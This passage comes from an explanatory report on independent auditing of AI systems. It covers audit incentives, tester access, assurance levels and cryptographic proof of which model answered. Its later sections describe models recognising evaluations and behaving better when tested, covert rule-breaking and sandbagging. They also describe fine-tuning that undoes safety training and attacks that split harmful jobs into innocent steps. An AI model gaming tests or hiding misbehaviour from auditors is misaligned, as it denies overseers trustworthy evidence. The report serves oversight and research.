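The best evidence that these arrangements change what auditors report comes from a two-year randomised experiment on factory audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

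Since 1996, Gujarat had required yearly audits of plants with high pollution potential. For the plants in the study, a private auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report.

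But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system, which differed from the usual one in four ways:

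1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges weren't allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they weren't competing for the work.
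4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the usual system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

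| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat checks found that 59% exceeded it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention.

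In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system. The reform therefore didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors, and checking an auditor's character or qualifications would have missed most of the problem.

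The hospital can use these results in its earlier calculation, where the value of an outside test depended mainly on how many false claims passed. In Gujarat's usual system, about 44 of every 100 readings were over the limit, and auditors reported about 29 of those, or roughly 65%, as compliant. Under the reform, they reported about 14% of violations as compliant. If auditors of triage software passed false claims at the same rates and still passed 95% of true ones, a passed audit would raise the hospital's confidence in a claim from 0.70 to 0.77 under the usual system and to 0.94 under the reformed one. The vendor's own report, which costs the hospital nothing, raised it to 0.73.

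More honest reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at comparison plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the researchers' own network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped.

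The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Without those penalties, the plants might have changed nothing even if the auditors had told the truth.

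The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. Because they introduced all four changes together, they couldn't tell how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had its own effect. The reform didn't reach plants that avoided audits, and about 30% of plants in each group filed no report in the first year.

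Gujarat kept the main ideas, and in 2015 its regulator introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, according to J-PAL. 3ie, which helped fund the study, adds in *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* that the new scheme included set fees and repeat checks. India's national government followed in August 2025 with rules that also assign environmental auditors at random. The rules bar auditors with financial, family or past consulting ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that they leave gaps in authority and transparency that could still damage auditors' credibility.

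### How far the result applies to AI

Repeat checks work best when two competent people should get the same answer. A laboratory can measure sulphur dioxide twice and compare the numbers. In much the same way, a second team can check the triage assistant's miss rate by counting again in another sample of patients. But two careful auditors could honestly disagree about whether a frontier model poses a "very low" risk of sabotage. If an auditor's pay depended on matching a second opinion, the auditor might report whatever most colleagues were likely to think.

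The checker also needs to examine the same thing as the auditor. In Gujarat, the typical repeat check took place ten days after the original visit. An AI company could replace its model in that time, so it would have to keep the tested version available.

Random assignment requires enough auditors who can do each other's jobs. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and each visit took about a day. But few organisations can assess a frontier model, and learning how a developer works takes much longer than a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, though this also gives auditor and client more time to become friendly.

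Gujarat's plants had no choice about being audited, but a frontier developer that invites testers voluntarily could cancel the test if it were assigned an auditor. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the results might weaken if auditors and checkers began to collude. The experiment is strong evidence for changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked when the law requires an audit of something measurable. Audits of ordinary products such as the triage assistant fit that description better than audits of frontier models do.

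### Accountants, rating agencies and certifiers

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron's filings show that it paid Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, so losing Enron as a client over a strict audit could have cost Andersen about twice the audit fee. In early 2001, Andersen also took one of its accounting specialists, Carl Bass, off Enron matters after he objected to some of the company's transactions and Enron complained about him. Enron did not have to dismiss the whole firm to have a critic removed. Judgments of an AI auditor's independence should therefore count everything the AI company buys from it, including advice on how to pass the audit.

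Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for auditors, inspects samples of their work and can fine them. In 2024, the board's staff reported that in 46% of the audits they had inspected the year before, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure for the following year was 39%. The staff choose many audits because they are risky, so these figures overstate how common the problem is. The inspectors found these faults by examining the auditors' files, which investors could not have done by reading the published opinions.

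Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Congress's commission on the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad forecasts of house prices caused some of those errors, so the figure doesn't show how much harm the fees did. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies with more specific evidence. One compared ratings of the same companies from an agency that borrowers pay and an agency that investors pay, and found a larger gap where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. The other found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored securities made more accurate judgments than the more business-oriented team that rated them. An AI audit firm should therefore keep the people who win and look after clients away from decisions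 about findings.

TÜV Rheinland failed to detect industrial silicone in PIP's breast implants for a different reason. It always announced its visits, and PIP's founder admitted to French police that he had told his staff to hide the truth from the certifier. Health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. Even an auditor with no financial ties to PIP could have missed the fraud by arriving on an agreed date and looking at what the company had prepared. AI testers should sometimes use a product as ordinary customers, without telling the company, to check that they get the same model the company supplied for the official test.

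### Changing who pays and who chooses

Philanthropy and payments from developers currently fund most organisations that assess frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues list several alternative sources of funding, including insurers, a regulator's fund, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend one yet because there is so little evidence, but in January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year. They focus particularly on insurers and regulators, which have more reason to want an accurate assessment.

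An insurer's interests still differ from a patient's. It loses money only when a patient makes a claim, so it might pay too little attention to mistakes that patients never discover.

A levy on vendors' sales would break the link between an auditor's income and its client's satisfaction. Suppose 40 vendors have combined sales of €400 million, and each needs a €50,000 audit. A levy of 0.5% would cover the €2 million cost. A vendor with sales of €1 million would pay €5,000, but one with sales of €50 million would pay €250,000 and would probably complain that it was subsidising its competitors. Whoever runs the fund that collects the levy must also set the audit fee high enough to pay for a real test, without competing bids as a guide to a reasonable price.

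Pooled money doesn't help much if companies still choose their auditors, because they can keep rewarding the lenient ones with work. A third body could prevent that by assigning auditors itself, but it might send a specialist in hiring software to test a medical product. It would also become an obvious target for lobbying. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to some complex securities. The final law replaced this with a study, and the financial regulator never adopted the plan. For triage software, a regulator could choose an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms and let the vendor reject one firm for a stated reason.

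### Rules for auditors and their staff

Cooling-off periods require people to wait before moving between a company and its auditor. This makes it harder for a company to reward an auditor with a job, or for an auditor to end up judging their own past work. But it also keeps some of the few people with the right skills off the audits that need them most. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks on an audit team without leading it.

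AI auditors may also struggle to meet limits on how much of their income comes from one client. Other industries often consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An audit firm with equal income from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. The firm could take on other kinds of work, or regulators could set a higher limit, which Brundage and colleagues think may be necessary.

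Disclosing commercial ties is the easiest remedy. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose any potential conflicts of interest when they report results. But readers may not know how much to discount a report after learning of a conflict. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't allow for it enough. Disclosure is much more useful to a hospital that can choose a different auditor than to one that has only a single report to rely on.

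### Checking the auditors

For accreditation, the Partnership on AI recommends public registers of assessors, regular checks of their skills, a way for whistleblowers to complain, and published disciplinary decisions, with removal from the register when necessary. These measures take time and money, and demanding entry requirements could protect established firms from new competitors. Accreditation alone is also a weak safeguard, since every auditor in the Gujarat experiment was certified.

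Making auditors legally liable for careless work would give them a reason to resist pressure from clients. Brundage and colleagues worry that audit firms, usually much smaller than the companies they examine, would refuse to assess the riskiest systems. They therefore propose giving auditors the same conditional legal protection they recommend for outside researchers. The Partnership on AI would require professional insurance once insurers offer it. Liability could also change the audits. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) reports a suggestion that auditors who face lawsuits should stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions. Confirming that the triage vendor has a written testing policy carries less legal risk than judging whether its tests were good enough.

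The PIP case shows how uncertain liability can be. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021. If AI laws don't state what an auditor owes to patients and other outsiders, courts may take years to decide.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. They suggest it could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Repeat audits are probably the most valuable remedy on the list, because they check the auditor's work directly and not just the auditor's contracts and qualifications.

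Inspecting auditors is expensive, and the inspectors need supervision too. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly by hiring people from the PCAOB. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI oversight body would have to recruit from an even smaller group of experts. Brundage and colleagues propose filling many of the seats on its board with people from outside both AI and auditing, and having several governments share the power to appoint them.

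### Too few independent experts

A serious objection to strict independence rules is that the people able to audit frontier models often come from the developers, hope to work for them, or depend on them for access. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessments of frontier AI safety. If the rules exclude most of them, the remaining auditors may not understand the models they audit.

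METR shows how difficult independence is even for a careful organisation. It says that it hasn't accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided it with access and credit, according to METR's description of its partnerships. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that it competes with the same developers for staff because the arguments it has to check are increasingly complex. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR hasn't meant to claim that it has audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight.

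Brundage and colleagues observe that testers in this position may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their access to future models. METR has publicly disputed some of Anthropic's reasoning, so access doesn't guarantee agreement. But the published record can't show how often testers hold back, because outsiders can't see the criticisms they decided not to make.

Full independence isn't available for most frontier audits today, but that doesn't mean developers should control the rest of the process. Access is the easiest part to change. A law or standard contract could give qualified testers the right to examine a model and require the developer to explain any refusal, so that testers wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill. A public fund could pay for their computing credit.

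Expertise is harder to separate from the companies, but an audit involves several kinds of work. A former OpenAI engineer might be the best person to explain how an OpenAI model was trained, but someone with no ties to the company can decide what that explanation implies, then write and sign the conclusion. Accountants and security specialists can check records and access controls without having built a model. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the necessary technical skills, though their universities may receive money from developers too.

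Until there are more auditors, each report should state who selected the auditor, who paid and in what form, who set the scope, who could block publication, who could end the work early, and what other ties the auditor had to the developer. Readers could then give less weight to a report whose author relied on the developer for access, without dismissing it.

The shortage affects the hospital much less, because the doctors and statisticians who could measure the triage assistant's miss rate don't need to have worked at an AI company or been invited by one. A vendor that says only its own contacts are qualified for this work should have to explain why.

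## What testers need to see, and how much assurance it gives

Even independent testers can reach the wrong conclusion if they see too little. Suppose a university group with no ties to the triage vendor sends the assistant old patient records and counts the urgent cases it misses. The group can't tell whether those records were in the model's training data, whether a cleverly worded message could fool the assistant, or whether the vendor ran other tests and withheld the bad results. To answer those questions, the group would need access to the training data, the model's internal workings and the vendor's staff.

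### What each kind of access supports

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that testers needed more than questions and answers, which were all that most outside audits of the leading models had relied on. They borrowed the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and introduced "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, data and other information about how a company built a system and uses it. The table applies their categories to the triage assistant and lists staff interviews on a separate row.

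| Access | What the tester gets | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | How often the assistant misses patients like those in the test | Why it misses them, and whether a rare message could fool it |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probability the model gave each answer | Which patients it nearly put in the wrong group | What the rest of the model is doing |
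| White-box | All of the model's internal numbers, and the ability to train it further | Whether a message designed to fool it can succeed | How the vendor chose its data and tests |
| Documents and data | Training data, code and internal test results | Whether the test cases were in the training data | Whether staff followed the written procedures |
| Staff | Interviews with people who build, approve and use the system | How the company makes decisions in practice | Anything the staff don't know or won't admit |

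A black-box tester can prove that a fault exists by finding it, but Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of questions can prove there are no faults. The hospital's random sample can put a limit on the average miss rate, but it reveals very little about someone deliberately trying to jump the queue, because the sample may not include such a person.

White-box access is much better than black-box access for finding deliberate attacks. The tester can calculate how each small change to a message would alter the model's answer, then keep making the changes that push it furthest towards a mistake. A black-box tester has to find those changes by trial and error. Outsiders, including criminals, can sometimes get the white-box advantage by designing attacks on an openly available model and then trying them on a closed one. Researchers produced some of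 the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

A tester with white-box access can also fine-tune a model to see whether harmful abilities the developer tried to remove come back. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. The triage vendor fine-tuned its rented model on medical data, so it could have weakened some of the developer's safeguards without noticing.

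A tester can sometimes learn more from a model's internal calculations than from its answers. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester, who sees only the answers, can try many conversations and find no flattery. A white-box tester, who can also see the internal calculations, would have stronger evidence that the model won't treat conservative and liberal users differently if its internal state doesn't differ between them. The methods for reading these internal states are imperfect, so a tester who finds no difference may have missed one.

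*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum for any informative audit, because it provides evidence of how the particular system behaves in practice. An auditor who had read every document about the triage assistant but never run it would lack the most direct evidence of how it behaves. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model and carry less risk of leaking trade secrets.

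The access a tester needs therefore depends on the claim being tested. Black-box tests on new, randomly chosen cases are enough to estimate the miss rate. If the vendor claims that no patient can manipulate the assistant, the tester needs white-box access. If the vendor claims that none of its test cases were in the training data, someone has to look at the training data.

Documents are of limited use without people to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. An interview might have revealed Boeing's simulator test, because several employees knew about it and the FAA didn't.

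*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an assessment method based on interviews with everyone involved in a system, from managers and developers to the people it affects. The assessor compares their answers with a list of good practices and also examines the data, the model and its results. The researchers tried the method on a company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each system. They didn't try to show that better processes cause better results, so testers would still need to measure the miss rate even after a good interview with the triage vendor.

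### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, based on the auditor's access, time and methods. The level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, even if the conclusion is that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
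|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, several versions | Already possible | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box, key systems | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, all models | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus computing hardware and tamper-evident records | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

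**AAL-1.** The audit covers a single system. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, spends a limited time trying to break the safeguards, and interviews a few key staff. The auditor could then report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, and the audit can't rule out abilities that take skill to draw out, systems the company didn't mention, or deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level.

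At **AAL-2**, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly. This includes repeating a sample of the company's tests, switching off safeguards to see what the model does without them, and looking for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The auditor also checks statistically that customers are using the audited model, reads release records and past incident reports, and interviews staff in several departments. Such an audit could establish that the company's test results are genuine and that it followed its own release procedure. It should catch carelessness and selective reporting, but could miss a secret training run, a sophisticated fraud or a problem in an area the auditor didn't sample.

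At **AAL-3**, the auditor can examine any system or decision, read internal messages about safety, and monitor the company's models and computing use for years. Someone other than the company has to pay for the audit. An auditor with this access could confirm that the company hasn't secretly trained a model above an agreed size. Deceiving the auditor would take something difficult, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment, colluding with several other parties or compromising the supply of chips.

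At **AAL-4**, auditors assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make surprise inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues think governments might eventually need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. Even then, auditors couldn't rule out an unforeseen evasion method or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

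Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon, and they considered AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote.

"Black-box" is also broader in this scheme than in the 2024 paper. An AAL-1 auditor sees the probabilities behind a model's answers, which Casper and colleagues would call grey-box access. A reader of an audit report should therefore check what the auditor saw rather than rely on the label alone.

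### Whether any audit has reached AAL-2

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team much greater access, similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

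The argument for putting evaluators inside companies is that testing a model just before release is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that the model could do serious harm in that time. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which nobody can test from outside. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in it because it wants to do this kind of work.

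Two METR reviews, published about two weeks apart, show what difference access makes. Both examine Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its models. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review of this one section relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

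For the later review, METR also had extensive unpublished data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. A company might prefer not to publish that finding, so its publication counts in favour of the arrangement.

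Readers can't easily judge who is right about the threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which is better than not knowing, but they can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

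This assessment is the nearest public candidate for AAL-2, though nobody seems to have assigned it a level. Its access to people and unpublished data looks deep enough. However, METR published only three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, and an AAL-2 audit should last for months. The assessment also focused on one kind of risk. Saying that any audit has reached AAL-2 would be premature, but METR's team could reach it by staying longer and covering more kinds of risk.

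Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who stay at a company, where they have a desk and go to Friday drinks, will find it harder to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Other developers may soon have auditors too. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. No published deadline covers what the auditors may see, so a company could keep its pledge with an AAL-1 audit or something weaker.

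### Accurate tests that support wrong conclusions

An auditor can test one thing correctly and still mislead people about another. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four common forms.

The first is *portfolio blindness*, testing only the best-known or best-behaved system and judging the whole company by the result. A frontier developer may also run experimental models, special versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A good result for the public chatbot doesn't cover any of these.

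In a *boundary mismatch*, the auditor checks security in the wrong place. A company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring while leaving the model's files poorly guarded. A thief who copied the files could run the model without any of those protections. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

*Configuration drift* happens when someone changes the settings or software around a model after the test. Suppose the triage assistant gives each patient an urgency score from 0 to 100 and flags everyone who scores above 30. Nurses complain about false alarms, so the vendor raises the cut-off to 40. An auditor who compared model versions would find no change, but urgent patients who score between 31 and 40 now have to wait, and the miss rate measured in the test no longer applies. The hospital's contract should require the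 vendor to report changes to settings as well as new models.

Finally, components that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still help cause harm when other software splits the job into many innocent-looking steps. The same problem can arise in a hospital without any attacker. Suppose one study finds that the assistant misses 2% of urgent patients, or 100 of the hospital's 5,000 a year, and another finds that nurses catch 90% of these mistakes when they recheck a patient. If the nurses recheck every patient the assistant marks as able to wait, only 10 urgent patients should be missed. But if they come to trust the assistant and recheck only one in ten, they will catch about 9 mistakes and miss 91. Both studies could be accurate, and the hospital would still miss about nine times as many patients as it expected. To detect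 this, someone has to test the nurses and the assistant together on an ordinary shift.

### When testers and the public use different versions

Testers can also get a misleading result if they test a different configuration from the one the public uses. Suppose a non-profit asks a chatbot questions about how to vote and finds that one answer in ten is wrong, but it sent the questions through the developer interface, which other companies use to build products on the chatbot's model.

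The chatbot's developer could reasonably object that some safeguards might have been inactive during the test. A consumer chatbot may include instructions, web searches or filters that are missing from the developer interface, and voters who use the website are entitled to a test that covers it. But if the non-profit repeated the test on the website and got similar results, missing safeguards couldn't explain most of the errors. Publishing separate error rates for the two interfaces, with the questions and dates, would be the easiest way to settle the matter.

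The results from the developer interface would still be useful to a company building a voter-information service on the same model. The company would start from that interface and would need to know how often the model is wrong without extra safeguards. The triage vendor is in the same position with its rented model.

### When a model recognises a test

Passing a test gives less assurance if the model behaves better when it detects one. Cars have done the same. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but an AI model may learn during training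 to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Current models are fairly good at telling test conversations from real ones. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Stronger models have come out since.

A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. In tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear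 in ordinary use.

The written reasoning is becoming less useful as a warning. In the Transluce experiments that varied what models knew about the user, older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised who was asking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is not visible in newer models.

A simple calculation shows the effect on a test result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 6% of ordinary tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The tester will measure:

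0.20 × 6% = 1.2%

The model would seem to meet a 2% limit while exceeding it threefold in use. A larger sample wouldn't help, because ten times as many tests would only measure the 1.2% more precisely.

Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubts that random samples of real use are enough, since they reveal a new problem only after it has happened. White-box access allows experiments that outsiders can't run if they can only read the model's answers. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic describes suppressing the internal patterns that seemed to represent recognition that a situation was artificial. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common.

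The hospital has less reason to worry, because old patient records sent through the normal interface look much like new ones. They give the assistant few signs that it is being tested, and it has no obvious reason to perform better on a test. The problem is more serious for claims that a frontier model won't deceive its users or attack other systems. A pass there shows that the model behaved well under the test's conditions, but it is weaker evidence of what the model will do when nobody seems to be checking.

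### Checking a model without leaking it

Developers have good reasons not to hand over everything. A stolen frontier model could help criminals, and an auditor who also works for a competitor might pass on trade secrets. Casper and colleagues argue that companies can give deep access while keeping the model on their own computers.

One method is to let auditors run white-box tests remotely, through a connection that doesn't let them copy the model. They might develop a test on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. But some results can reveal enough about a model for someone to reconstruct part of it. A developer who refuses a request may therefore have good grounds, or may be using security as an excuse. Casper and colleagues suggest a formal process for settling disagreements over such refusals.

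Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company. This gives them more freedom but costs more, because they have to be there in person. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Brundage and colleagues mention a similar practice in company takeovers, where a separate "clean team" examines confidential records and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. They add that the audited company shouldn't be able to watch the auditors' tests, because it could then prepare its models for the next round.

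A secure computing environment, or enclave, can protect both a developer's model and an auditor's secret test. The processor isolates a program and its data from everyone else, including the computer's owner, and produces a signed record of the software it is running. A separate key server releases the keys to the encrypted data only if that software is on an approved list. The developer could load the model into the enclave and the auditor could load the test. The auditor would learn the agreed results without seeing the model, and the developer wouldn't see the test questions.

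Someone still has to decide which software to approve as trustworthy. In a design Anthropic has described, that is whoever controls the key server. Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the software and run their own key servers. An outsider would find that much more convincing than a key server run by the company under audit.

These methods are still immature. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried enclaves for mutually protected tests, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes work on several ways to produce evidence without unrestricted access to a model. One is recomputation, in which a checker repeats a calculation and compares the results.

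### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can address a narrower problem that matters a great deal to the hospital. The cloud service could secretly replace the triage vendor's model with a cheaper one that also gives fluent and plausible answers. An outside tester has a similar problem, because the model a company supplies for testing may not be the one it gives to customers.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. It works in three steps:

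1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model, a kind of digital fingerprint that it can't later match to a different model.
2. When the model answers a request, the provider's computer generates a proof that the answer came from the committed model.
3. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment.

The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning the customer can check the calculation without learning the model's internal numbers. A developer can therefore prove that it is using the model while keeping the model secret.

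Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the time, data and computation that proofs require for Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and then covers roughly 16 million requests. For a request of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the proof is about 19 megabytes, and a customer needs about 17 seconds to check it on an ordinary multi-core processor. The provider does most of the computation. Generating proofs takes about 72 times as much work per graphics processor as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

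This takes far too much computation for everyday use but is a large improvement. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), published nine months earlier, cited a 2024 estimate that zero-knowledge checks were thousands of times slower than normal running. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) consider the computation needed for existing proofs prohibitive and propose a lighter kind in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*.

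The hospital wouldn't need a proof for every patient. Suppose the cloud service secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of requests. If the hospital picked 59 past answers at random and demanded proofs, the chance that all 59 came from the right model would be:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

The hospital would therefore have about a 95% chance of catching the substitution, and its computer could check 59 proofs of that size in about 17 minutes. The method works only if the provider keeps the records needed to generate proofs later and doesn't know in advance which answers the hospital will choose to check. The hospital would also have to treat a missing proof as a failure.

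A valid proof shows where an answer came from, but not that the answer is right or the model is safe. It also doesn't show what data the developer used in training, or what other software did with the answer. If the triage vendor raised its cut-off from 30 to 40, every proof would still be valid, but more patients with urgent needs would wait. The tester's report must include the model's commitment, or the hospital can't tell whether the model that passed the test is the one it is using.

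The software that checks the proofs could have faults too. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical arguments, to prove that the method is sound. But the team doesn't promise that the method's technical paper, Lean version and working code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

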